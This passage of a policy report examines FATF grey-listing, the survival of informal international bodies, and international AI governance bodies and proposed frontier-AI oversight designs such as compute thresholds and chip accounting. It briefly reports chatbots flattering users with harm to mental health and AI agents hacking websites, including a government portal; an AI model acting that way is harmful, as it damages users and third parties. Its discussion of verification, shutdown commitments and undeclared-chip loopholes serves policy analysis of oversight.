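A grey-listing does not prohibit any transaction. American banks, for example, get their legal duties from American law, and a listing does not oblige them to investigate every customer with links to the country. But Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the US Treasury's financial crimes office told banks in October 2026 to consider FATF's position when they review their procedures. The European Union goes further by requiring banks to apply extra checks to countries on its own high-risk list, which largely follows FATF's.

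A bank that earns little from a listed country may decide the extra work is not worth it. Investors may treat the list as a convenient guide to risk. Private companies thus enforce a standard that has no legal force of its own, much as timber buyers enforce certification schemes in Krisch's account of liquid authority.

Early studies of FATF listing found weak or mixed effects. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) found stronger evidence. It covered 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and used machine learning to choose which other influences to control for. When FATF grey-listed a country, capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other inflows such as bank loans all declined.

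Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a smaller drop of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For a country with a GDP of $20 billion a quarter, the two estimates imply very different losses:

2021 estimate: 7.6% × $20 billion ≈ $1.5 billion
2026 estimate: 1.3% to 2.6% × $20 billion = $260 million to $520 million

The studies measure slightly different things. Banks often know that a country is under review and may withdraw before FATF lists it. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate this early reaction from the effect of the listing itself. Their lower estimate is therefore a better guide to the additional effect of being listed, though not to the full effect of a bad evaluation. They also found that removal from the list reversed only 40 to 70 per cent of the decline, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

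Neither study shows that grey-listing reduces money laundering. Kida and Paetzold found signs that a little of the missing money had moved to informal channels, where it would be harder to trace.

### Complaints from listed states

Governments objected to FATF's lists from the start. In 2000 it named 15 countries and territories as "non-cooperative", including Russia, Israel, the Philippines and several small islands. None was a member, so none had a say in the standards or the decision. The IMF and the World Bank also disliked the coercive approach, and FATF agreed to stop adding names while the two institutions helped to assess countries. It now lists members too, and has grey-listed Turkey and South Africa.

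Some governments call the lists political. In 2021 India's foreign minister told members of his party that his government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the grey list. Pakistan cited the remark as proof that India was misusing FATF, but kept working on its action plans and left the list in 2022. Ukraine, by contrast, complains that FATF has not blacklisted Russia. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but its members have not agreed to Ukraine's repeated requests for a blacklisting.

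Poor countries object to the burden. FATF's president said in October 2026 that assessors had given the lowest rating to 84 per cent of the results they examined in the least developed countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. These countries may pass laws mainly to satisfy assessors but lack the staff to enforce them. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, cited by Lagarda and Verastegui, argue that listing can trap developing economies in this kind of superficial compliance. The plenary responded by agreeing to tailor assessments to countries with little administrative capacity.

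The charge of double standards is harder to answer. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a duty to report who owns them, although FATF expects governments to have access to this information. FATF's plenary adopted its latest evaluation of the United States in October 2026, with publication due in December. A lenient report would strengthen the suspicion that FATF is stricter with weak countries than with its founders.

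### Whether informal bodies last longer

Informal bodies might be expected to last longer than formal ones if they avoided serious opposition, and at first sight they do. Of the 149 informal organisations on Vabulas and Snidal's list, 19 (13 per cent) had ended without a replacement by 2017. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that 218 of 561 formal organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 (39 per cent) no longer existed in 2015.

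The comparison is misleading, because informal organisations are mostly much younger. Suppose that every organisation has a 1 per cent chance of ending in any given year, whatever its form. The share that has ended then depends only on age:

after 20 years: 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%
after 50 years: 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

The informal organisations that were still running in their original form were 19 years old on average, so a gap of roughly the observed size could appear even if informality made no difference. Vabulas and Snidal urge caution for this reason. The organisations they count as survivors also include 36 that had later acquired a treaty, a secretariat or both, so some lasted by becoming more formal.

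However, in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) examined 150 formal organisations and found that only secretariat size explained which ones died, and that those with more staff were more likely to survive. Negotiators often work hard on clauses that make a treaty more flexible, but these had no effect. Organisations with weaker institutions were more likely to be replaced by a successor.

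In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) also stresses the role of staff. She looked at economic organisations since 1950 and found that about 52 per cent were functioning, 38 per cent were "zombies" that still existed but achieved little, and 10 per cent were essentially dead. Organisations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented people and act independently.

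These results suggest that an informal body without staff would be fragile, but the studies did not test this. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out informal bodies and bodies created by other organisations. Debre and Dijkstra used a dataset that includes only organisations with a treaty. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* found that the risk of death rises with the share of members that leave, but it too covers only organisations with a formal agreement and a secretariat. FATF and the Basel Committee have no treaty, but because they have secretariats, they would not meet Vabulas and Snidal's definition of an informal organisation either.

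Leaving informal bodies out of a study can change its findings. When Roger and Rowan repeated three well-known studies with data on both forms, some of the original findings did not hold for informal organisations. Even basic facts, such as the average number of members, depend on how informal organisations are defined. Vabulas and Snidal found that informal organisations had 24 members on average, compared with 37 for formal ones, while *The new terrain of global governance*, which uses a broader definition, found that the two forms were similar in size.

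A body's survival is a poor measure of how much opposition it faces. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that many formal organisations ended amid wars and other geopolitical upheavals, which can destroy a body that nobody opposed. The WHO, by contrast, has many opponents but is in no danger of closing.

### Less opposition or different opposition

Most bodies without a treaty probably do meet less opposition, but mainly because they decide so little. Few people would protest against officials who meet once a year and issue a statement. A fair comparison would need treaty and non-treaty bodies with similar powers, which the large datasets do not offer. FATF's experience suggests that a body without a treaty attracts opposition once its decisions impose serious burdens.

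Members can also leave bodies that have no treaty. The American withdrawal order of January 2026 included such bodies, such as the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Counterterrorism Forum. It did not include FATF, whose standards the United States has long used to pressure Iran and North Korea.

There is better evidence that bodies without a treaty meet opposition on different grounds. Opponents of a treaty-based body can base their arguments on the treaty's text, as Russia did at the OPCW and the United States did at the WTO. A country that FATF lists has no treaty text to cite, but it can object that it never accepted FATF's authority, that FATF's members chose one another, or that they apply their standards unequally. Of these complaints, only unequal application is equally common against treaty-based bodies.

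Non-members also have fewer ways to resist, since they have no dues to withhold and no membership to give up. They can lobby members, adopt the rules without applying them, or take the subject to another body. African governments took international tax rules to the United Nations after more than 100 countries had negotiated them in a non-treaty forum run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. They complained that rich countries dominated the talks, and in 2023 they persuaded the General Assembly to begin work on a framework convention with protocols. Other governments had avoided the formality of a treaty, but African governments wanted it because it would give each of them a vote and a text to rely on.

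## The AI bodies created so far and the disputes over them

Since 2024, governments have created several international bodies for artificial intelligence, some of them by treaty. As far as official accounts show, none of these bodies has the power to inspect a laboratory, license a model or punish a state. Yet the United States voted against appointing the members of a UN panel that only writes reports, rejected France's proposal for a G7 group, and dismissed a Chinese-led organisation three weeks before any country signed its founding agreement.

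| Body | Founding act | Powers | Members | Main opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | UN resolution, 2025 | Reporting on the evidence | 40 experts | United States |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | The same resolution | Discussion | Open to all 193 UN members | United States |
| Network of AI institutes | Agreement among governments, 2024 | Comparing methods of testing | Ten founding members | No open opponent |
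| World AI Cooperation Organization | Agreement signed in 2026 | Promoting cooperation | 29 founding states | United States |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Treaty, 2024 | Reviewing how parties apply it | European and other states, and the EU | Campaign groups that think it too weak |

### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution created a scientific panel to summarise AI research for governments, and a Global Dialogue where governments could discuss it.

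The consensus lasted about six months. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to approve the 40 experts the Secretary-General had proposed for the panel. The United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat told the Assembly that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Since the panel cannot oblige a state to do anything, the objection seems to have been to the UN having any role in AI.

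The panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, published its first report in July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the report's findings. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. The length of software task that AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling these systems lag behind. The report also documents links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

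The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. This may protect the panel's epistemic authority, but Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the report had not established the panel's independence.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computers and public services) first. Most other groups put safety first.

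The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped get both bodies created, told Stokel-Walker that members can review them only in 2027 or 2028. He hopes they will then get "more teeth" and start working on norms and principles.

### The network of AI institutes

Several governments have public institutes that test advanced AI models. In May 2024 they agreed in Seoul to connect these institutes, and that November the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met for the first time, in San Francisco. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

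In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name, and the Trump administration had turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network began with the broad aim of a shared approach to AI safety, but now concentrates on how to measure what a model can do. Members test the same models together to find out why their results differ.

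The network cannot require a company to hand over a model, so access depends on what each institute can arrange in its own country. The American centre, for instance, has voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the US government up to 30 days' access before release, but explicitly rules out compulsory licensing.

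These limits probably explain why the United States stayed in the network while opposing the UN panel. Each member decides what its own institute will do, and no majority can outvote it. Other governments have since tried to build on the network, as France did in two proposals in autumn 2026.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found it, with headquarters in Shanghai. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The report lists aims but no powers, and gives no date for the agreement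 to take effect.

The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. No Western country signed. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, which gave the organisation some UN recognition.

A week later, experts at a closed discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues called the organisation more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also thought few African countries had joined, but *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters count of ten African founders, about a third of the total.

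Some Chinese scholars want a much stronger body. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang of Sun Yat-sen University proposes an organisation that would set binding safety standards for civilian AI, monitor compliance and help poorer countries obtain the technology. States would start with a framework convention and add protocols. This is Huang's own plan, not a description of the agreement, but it shows how an organisation with modest aims might acquire authority later.

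### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires its parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

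The convention delegates very little authority. Its parties hold a conference to discuss how they apply it, but the conference cannot inspect or punish them. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties may exempt activities that protect national security. Governments must apply the convention's principles to their own use of AI, but may choose how to deal with risks from private companies.

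Campaign groups objected most to the freedom the treaty gives governments in how they deal with private companies. The United States had pressed for this freedom during the negotiations, and the Biden administration signed the treaty on the first day it was open, along with the EU and the United Kingdom. A signature alone does not bind the United States to carry out the treaty.

### What governments say they want

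American officials reject global governance of AI itself more than the details of any one body. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau went further on 25 June 2026, saying "We must dispel the myth of AI global governance" and naming the UN and the planned organisation in Shanghai, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

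Landau was speaking at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of computer chips and other materials for AI. Its founding declaration is non-binding and had 24 signatories after the summit, including the EU. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI growth. Jacob Helberg, a senior official at the State Department, offered partners "innovation sovereignty", by which he meant that countries would specialise and work together instead of each trying to build everything itself.

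China presents itself as a partner for countries without their own AI industry. The Shanghai agreement, in Xinhua's translation, promises "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit". Chinese companies have arguably done more for this aim than China's diplomats, by releasing models anyone can download and adapt.

The European Union asks for common rules based on independent science. At the Geneva Dialogue, Roberto Viola of the European Commission warned against a race to the bottom. The EU's own example is mixed, since it had just postponed by 16 months the duties its AI law places on high-risk systems.

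Many developing countries care most about access to AI and a say in decisions. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, South Africa, China and Russia, called for AI governance centred on the UN that meets the needs of the Global South. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital rights campaigner who has advised the UN on AI, says the UN can ensure that other countries are "not simply the track that the AI race is run on". Governments of developing countries may see safety rules written by the countries that already have advanced AI as another way of keeping it from them.

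### The Security Council and the Chinese-American dialogue

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of advanced AI. Amodei had just called for slower frontier development. The Council could make binding rules, but only if neither the United States nor China used its veto.

In the same week, President Trump argued for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

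Yet Trump was willing to discuss the risks with Xi directly. On 25 September, after the two leaders met, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump had begun to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and soon told federal agencies to do the same. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

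Neither government delegated any authority by agreeing to talk. Each decides what to tell the other, and no secretariat or group of other states can judge whether it has been honest. A channel like this may help in an emergency, but it gives other states no information or vote.

### France's proposal to the G7

The G7 has no formal powers. At its June summit in Évian, member leaders had lunch with the heads of several AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules, but nothing binding came of it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

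The other members had another reason to want an arrangement with Washington. B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports that the US government had just barred foreigners on security grounds from using Anthropic's two most capable models. The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access.

France, which chaired the G7 in 2026, then tried to create a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Anne Le Hénanff, its digital minister, held two ministerial meetings in September and October. She later told the French Senate that the United States would not join the other six members in a common statement and had asked them to wait for its own assessment. UA.News' *USA nie poparły francuskiej inicjatywy dotyczącej bezpieczeństwa zaawansowanej AI* (2026), which relays a Politico Europe report,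 also says that an unnamed White House official called the plan poorly defined and feared it would create needless bureaucracy. The official pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which brings government and industry together in the United States.

After the meeting on 20 October, France could publish only a chair's statement, which did not need everyone's approval. The statement mentions a high-level group as one option. Even this option was modest, since the group would help the G7's separate channels for digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs to coordinate, for instance when a serious problem developed quickly (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*).

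The statement recommends using existing work, including that of the network of AI institutes and the Hiroshima AI Process. Japan launched that process in 2023, and 31 organisations have filed voluntary reports under its latest framework. The Japanese article points out that Japan gains from this approach because a new institution would reopen the question of who leads.

Le Hénanff planned to return to the subject in December. A G7 group needs the agreement of all its members, so a majority would not have been enough. The other six could cooperate without the United States, but American companies develop many of the models those countries most want to test.

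### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. Many of them then signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories:

- six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
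- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia;
- four civil society organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

The signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They also promised to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to report serious incidents, including cases where people lose control of a system. Developers agreed to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to make sure the models can be shut down. Governments agreed to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. According to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, they will also consider a specific mechanism for international cooperation.

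All of this is voluntary. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the text, but that such promises had not worked before without regulators to follow up.

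The published versions also differ by one important word, "verification". Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification", but the Canadian version omits it from the same sentence. Neither version gives international inspectors a right of access.

Macron announced "commitments from everyone" (translated by NDTV, 2026) on independent evaluation, sharing alerts and developers' responsibility, but this overstates the agreement. The prime ministers of the United Kingdom and Japan took part, as did Sierra Leone and, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but none of these countries was among the first signatories. Global News counts Japan as an endorser, but Japan is not on the official list. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration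 on AI safety and security* reports that China, Google and Meta had not signed either.

A country's absence from the list does not always mean it was opposed. Britain wanted to pursue its own plan through the G20, and Japan's prime minister supported more exchanges on risk but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. The American position is clearer, because the administration had already refused to join a similar text in the G7.

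### "Globalist regulation" and the plans for the G20

Ten days after the Paris meeting, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but that governments had to manage its "bad elements" very carefully. "So we oppose any form of globalist regulation," he said, and promised not to let anyone "control and stifle" the technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

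In his speech, Trump objected to anyone outside the United States deciding what American companies must do about the dangers of AI, but he did not deny those dangers. OpenAI's agents had recently hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and he was addressing leaders whose cooperation he would need if such an attack crossed a border.

Other governments looked for a way around this. On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented four principles to members of Parliament:

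- human control of AI;
- openness by laboratories about new advances;
- independent checks on how developers manage risk;
- the widest possible benefits from the technology.

He wants a pact based on them at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, although he told the MPs that agreeing on safeguards only then would be too late. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, based on reporting by Politico, describes a two-stage plan. Governments would begin with technical standards that companies could largely police themselves, and then seek a formal agreement, which the United States, China or both would probably resist.

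On 4 December King Charles presented another set of AI principles, which several AI companies helped to write but which were not meant as a basis for regulation. Britain was due to take over the G20 presidency from the United States at a summit in Florida later that month, where the American hosts were not expected to hold a separate session on AI. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the British government hopes for a "coalition of the willing".

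Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made a similar appeal after his government discovered that intruders, apparently using AI tools, had stolen information from its networks. ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA* (2026) reports that he promised to work through the G7, the G20 and smaller coalitions. He conceded that the United States took a different view, and thought the next six months would show whether the main AI powers could agree on safety measures.

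### Why such weak bodies meet opposition

The authority-politicisation nexus predicts little opposition to bodies like these, since they cannot overrule anyone. The opposition they have met conflicts with this prediction less than it first appears, because most of the open opposition comes from the United States. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against the UN panel's experts. There is also little sign of wide public argument about the bodies themselves, as opposed to AI. In this report's terms, they are contested but not very politicised.

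But the United States has several of the leading companies and most of the computing power, so its opposition matters far more than most other states' opposition would. It may be motivated by fear of what these bodies could become, rivalry with China, or domestic politics.

#### Fear of later authority

A government may oppose a weak body because it expects the body to become stronger. Blocking a panel or working group at the start is easier than removing an established inspectorate, which can take years. The 1991 Codex vote against hormone limits may have been a similar case.

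American officials often talk this way. They attack "governance" and "control", which the UN panel does not exercise, and hardly mention its reports. Their fear has some basis, since Oweke and others openly hope that the UN bodies will gain powers at the next review. This fear would also explain why the United States accepts the network of institutes, where an American agency controls what the country does.

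The G7 dispute fits less well. France's group would have worked among seven governments, each able to refuse, so it could hardly have become a global regulator against American wishes. The White House complained about vagueness and bureaucracy, which are more ordinary objections.

This explanation is also hard to refute, because a critic can always claim that a harmless body will become dangerous one day. A body's members could test it by credibly promising that the body will never gain certain powers and seeing whether the opposition fades. The WHO's members made such a promise about lockdowns, but it did little to persuade determined opponents.

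#### Rivalry between the United States and China

The rival organisations in Washington and Shanghai look like the competitive regime creation that Morse and Keohane described. China offers developing countries a seat in a new organisation, while the United States offers its partners a place in its supply chains. Landau criticised the Shanghai organisation by name, and Trump has repeatedly warned that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China.

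Rivalry is a good explanation for the Shanghai organisation. China already had a seat in the UN's discussions, so it did not need another forum just to talk about AI. Hosting its own forum gives China influence over the agenda and a claim to lead countries that feel excluded.

Rivalry between the United States and China explains the American decisions less well. The United States refused to join a G7 testing group made up of its closest allies, which did not include China, yet it agreed to a dialogue with China. If Washington mainly wanted to outdo Beijing, a group under Western control should have been attractive. Other countries have not divided neatly into two camps either. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and became a founder of the Shanghai organisation three weeks later.

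#### Politics at home

The change of American president is the best evidence that domestic politics affects how countries treat these bodies. Under Joe Biden, the United States sponsored the first UN resolution on AI, hosted the first meeting of the network of institutes and signed the Council of Europe's convention. Under Donald Trump, it voted against the UN panel and refused to join the French initiative. China was a rival under both presidents, so rivalry alone cannot explain the change.

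Trump's policy abroad also resembles his policy at home, where his administration relies on voluntary agreements and has ruled out licensing. He is unlikely to want foreign officials to regulate companies that he does not want American officials to regulate. The companies do not fully support this position, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call when the US government did not.

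The comparison between presidents has limits. A different president might also have become more cautious between 2024 and 2026, because AI systems became far more capable and the UN bodies moved from proposals to institutions. Even the Biden administration had resisted strict duties for private companies in the Council of Europe's treaty. American politics also cannot explain why developing countries distrust rules that put safety before access.

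Domestic politics still seems the strongest explanation for the American opposition, though many of the arguments reflect a fear that these bodies will gain authority later. If so, another president could reverse the policy as quickly as Trump did. But the next president takes office in January 2029, after the UN's members are due to review the panel and the Dialogue.

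## The proposed body to oversee frontier AI

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, signed on 21 September 2026 by 22 leaders from 20 states and the European Commission, asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. This body would be stronger than any that governments had created for AI by then. The proposal takes up one sentence in the text that the President of Finland published.

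### What the call leaves open

The sentence leaves most details open. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into a laboratory, or only publishing test methods for national institutes to use. The standards could be binding or voluntary. The leaders did not say which abilities they had in mind, who would measure them, or what states should do after meeting. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes an institution "under the UN framework", but the leaders only asked UN members to explore the idea and did not say that the institution would belong to the UN.

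The leaders also wanted companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release. Companies can't force their competitors to test, so governments would have to pass laws requiring it, which the leaders did not explicitly promise to do.

This vagueness probably helped to attract signatures. Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates all signed, though they want different things from AI. So did Kazakhstan, which had already joined both the American and the Chinese initiatives. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries a day later, one more than the Finnish list. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, were not among them.

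### What followed by December

UN Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed all three powers on the day of the launch, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Two days later, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

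The experts and executives who spoke there supported parts of the proposal. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do. Yoshua Bengio wanted governments to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to report incidents through a shared system. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with ways for states to evaluate models and with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected the whole approach, saying that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

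In November the governments and companies behind the Paris Call said their work built partly on the September text (Élysée). But they did not agree on shared limits on risk (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), so they did not advance the idea of a threshold.

The UN and Barbados then held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that he wanted compatible national approaches rather than a single model, and that the hosts' closing text was a political appeal without firm funding. The newspaper found no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Given these results,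 a Finnish minister, Lulu Ranne, was generous in saying that the summit had heeded the September call (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide how hard to push.

Later that week a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussing civilian AI. The United States and the European Union objected to it. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) gives 42. The Sputnik article also says the draft opposes the "monopolization" of AI by a few countries and corporations. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

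The resolution would not be binding, but the vote matters for the design of a future body. Because each state had one vote, 79 countries, about 41 per cent of the UN's members, outvoted the United States and the EU together. American officials who fear a "global regulator" can cite that result. None of these meetings opened negotiations on the body itself.

### The designs on offer

Others have worked out in more detail what such a body might do. Four designs differ mainly in how they would deal with a developer that goes too far:

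| Design | Main power | Membership | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Superintelligence Agency | Enforces a ban on large training runs, inspects data centres and orders pauses | States that join, which would deny AI chips to the rest | Treaty |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Orders a pause if audits find an unacceptable risk | States that join, acting through their AI institutes | Treaty |
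| Certification of jurisdictions | Certifies states whose own regulation meets a common standard | States that join, which would restrict trade with the rest | International organisation, with national trade laws to enforce its decisions |
| Coalition without a treaty | Publishes test results and shares warnings | States and companies that choose to sign | Political declaration |

The first comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders think that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* measures danger by the computing used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. This limit is very low, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI law presumes that a model poses a systemic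 risk. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance and submit their training code, and the agency could pause a run that looked dangerous.

To find hidden runs, the agency would track chips. Any linked group with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to stand in a declared building that inspectors can visit. A group exactly at that limit would take about two years at full speed to break the training ban:

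16 × 990 trillion ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second
10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 years

The limit for further training of an existing model is ten times lower, at 10²³ operations, so the same chips could exceed it in about 73 days at full speed, though chips rarely run that fast. The draft forbids such use of undeclared chips, but someone could still cheat on hardware that nobody had to declare. MIRI's drafters say their numbers are guesses and that they are not experts in international law.

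*Article III* of the draft gives the five permanent members of the UN Security Council seats on a 15-member council, but no veto. Baruch's plan of 1946 would also have removed the veto, and it failed. The council would have to approve each challenge inspection by a majority. This makes inspections harder to start than at the OPCW, where they go ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop them. Two-thirds of the council could dismiss the Director-General, and the article lists no required grounds for dismissal. José Bustani's removal from the OPCW shows how a powerful member might use such a clause.

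The conditional AI safety treaty, proposed by the Existential Risk Observatory, would demand less at first. It would require audits of training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power, and a network of national AI institutes could pause a project whose risks they found unacceptable. A government that doubts the danger can sign because it expects no pause to happen. But this postpones the argument over the danger until an institute finds a project too risky. By then, a company may have billions of dollars at stake and its government may want the model for its army.

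Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify states, not companies. Each government would license its own laboratories, and the organisation would check whether that government's rules and enforcement were good enough, so international inspectors might never need to enter a laboratory. Members would not import products that rely on AI from uncertified states or sell those states specialised chips. These sanctions would resemble a FATF listing but be more severe, and uncertified states would probably complain of double standards, as states listed by FATF have. Most members seem unlikely to cut off this trade with the United States if it failed an audit.

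In May 2026, OpenAI suggested a body led by the United States, and a month later the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance. American leadership would reduce Washington's fear of foreign control. But the main judge of American companies' safety would then be the government with the most to gain from their success. China would have little reason to accept the body's findings, and the Trump administration has shown no interest in leading a regulator.

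A coalition without a treaty could start immediately, and the Paris Call is arguably a first version of one. Its signatories plan a public repository for the test results they promised to publish, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Two weeks after the launch, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders supported it. He also argued that companies should have to accept its principles before entering a market (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). That would make a voluntary text a condition of trade, and the Codex food standards became much more contested when the WTO gave them a similar role.

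### The nuclear comparison

OpenAI's leaders cited the IAEA as a model in 2023, before Norway's prime minister did. The comparison has strengths. Nuclear technology and AI can both harm people far from the country that uses them, and both have peaceful uses that governments want to keep. In both cases, a government that holds back wants to know that its rivals are doing the same, and it will trust an inspector's findings more than their promises.

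Inspectors could audit AI chips much as they audit uranium. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. A data centre that starts with 20,000 chips, receives 5,000 and ships 1,000 should have 24,000 left. If inspectors find 23,400, someone has to account for the missing 600, which are enough for 37 groups of the largest size that MIRI would let states leave undeclared.

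Critics doubt that the comparison holds for the models themselves. They make four main objections:

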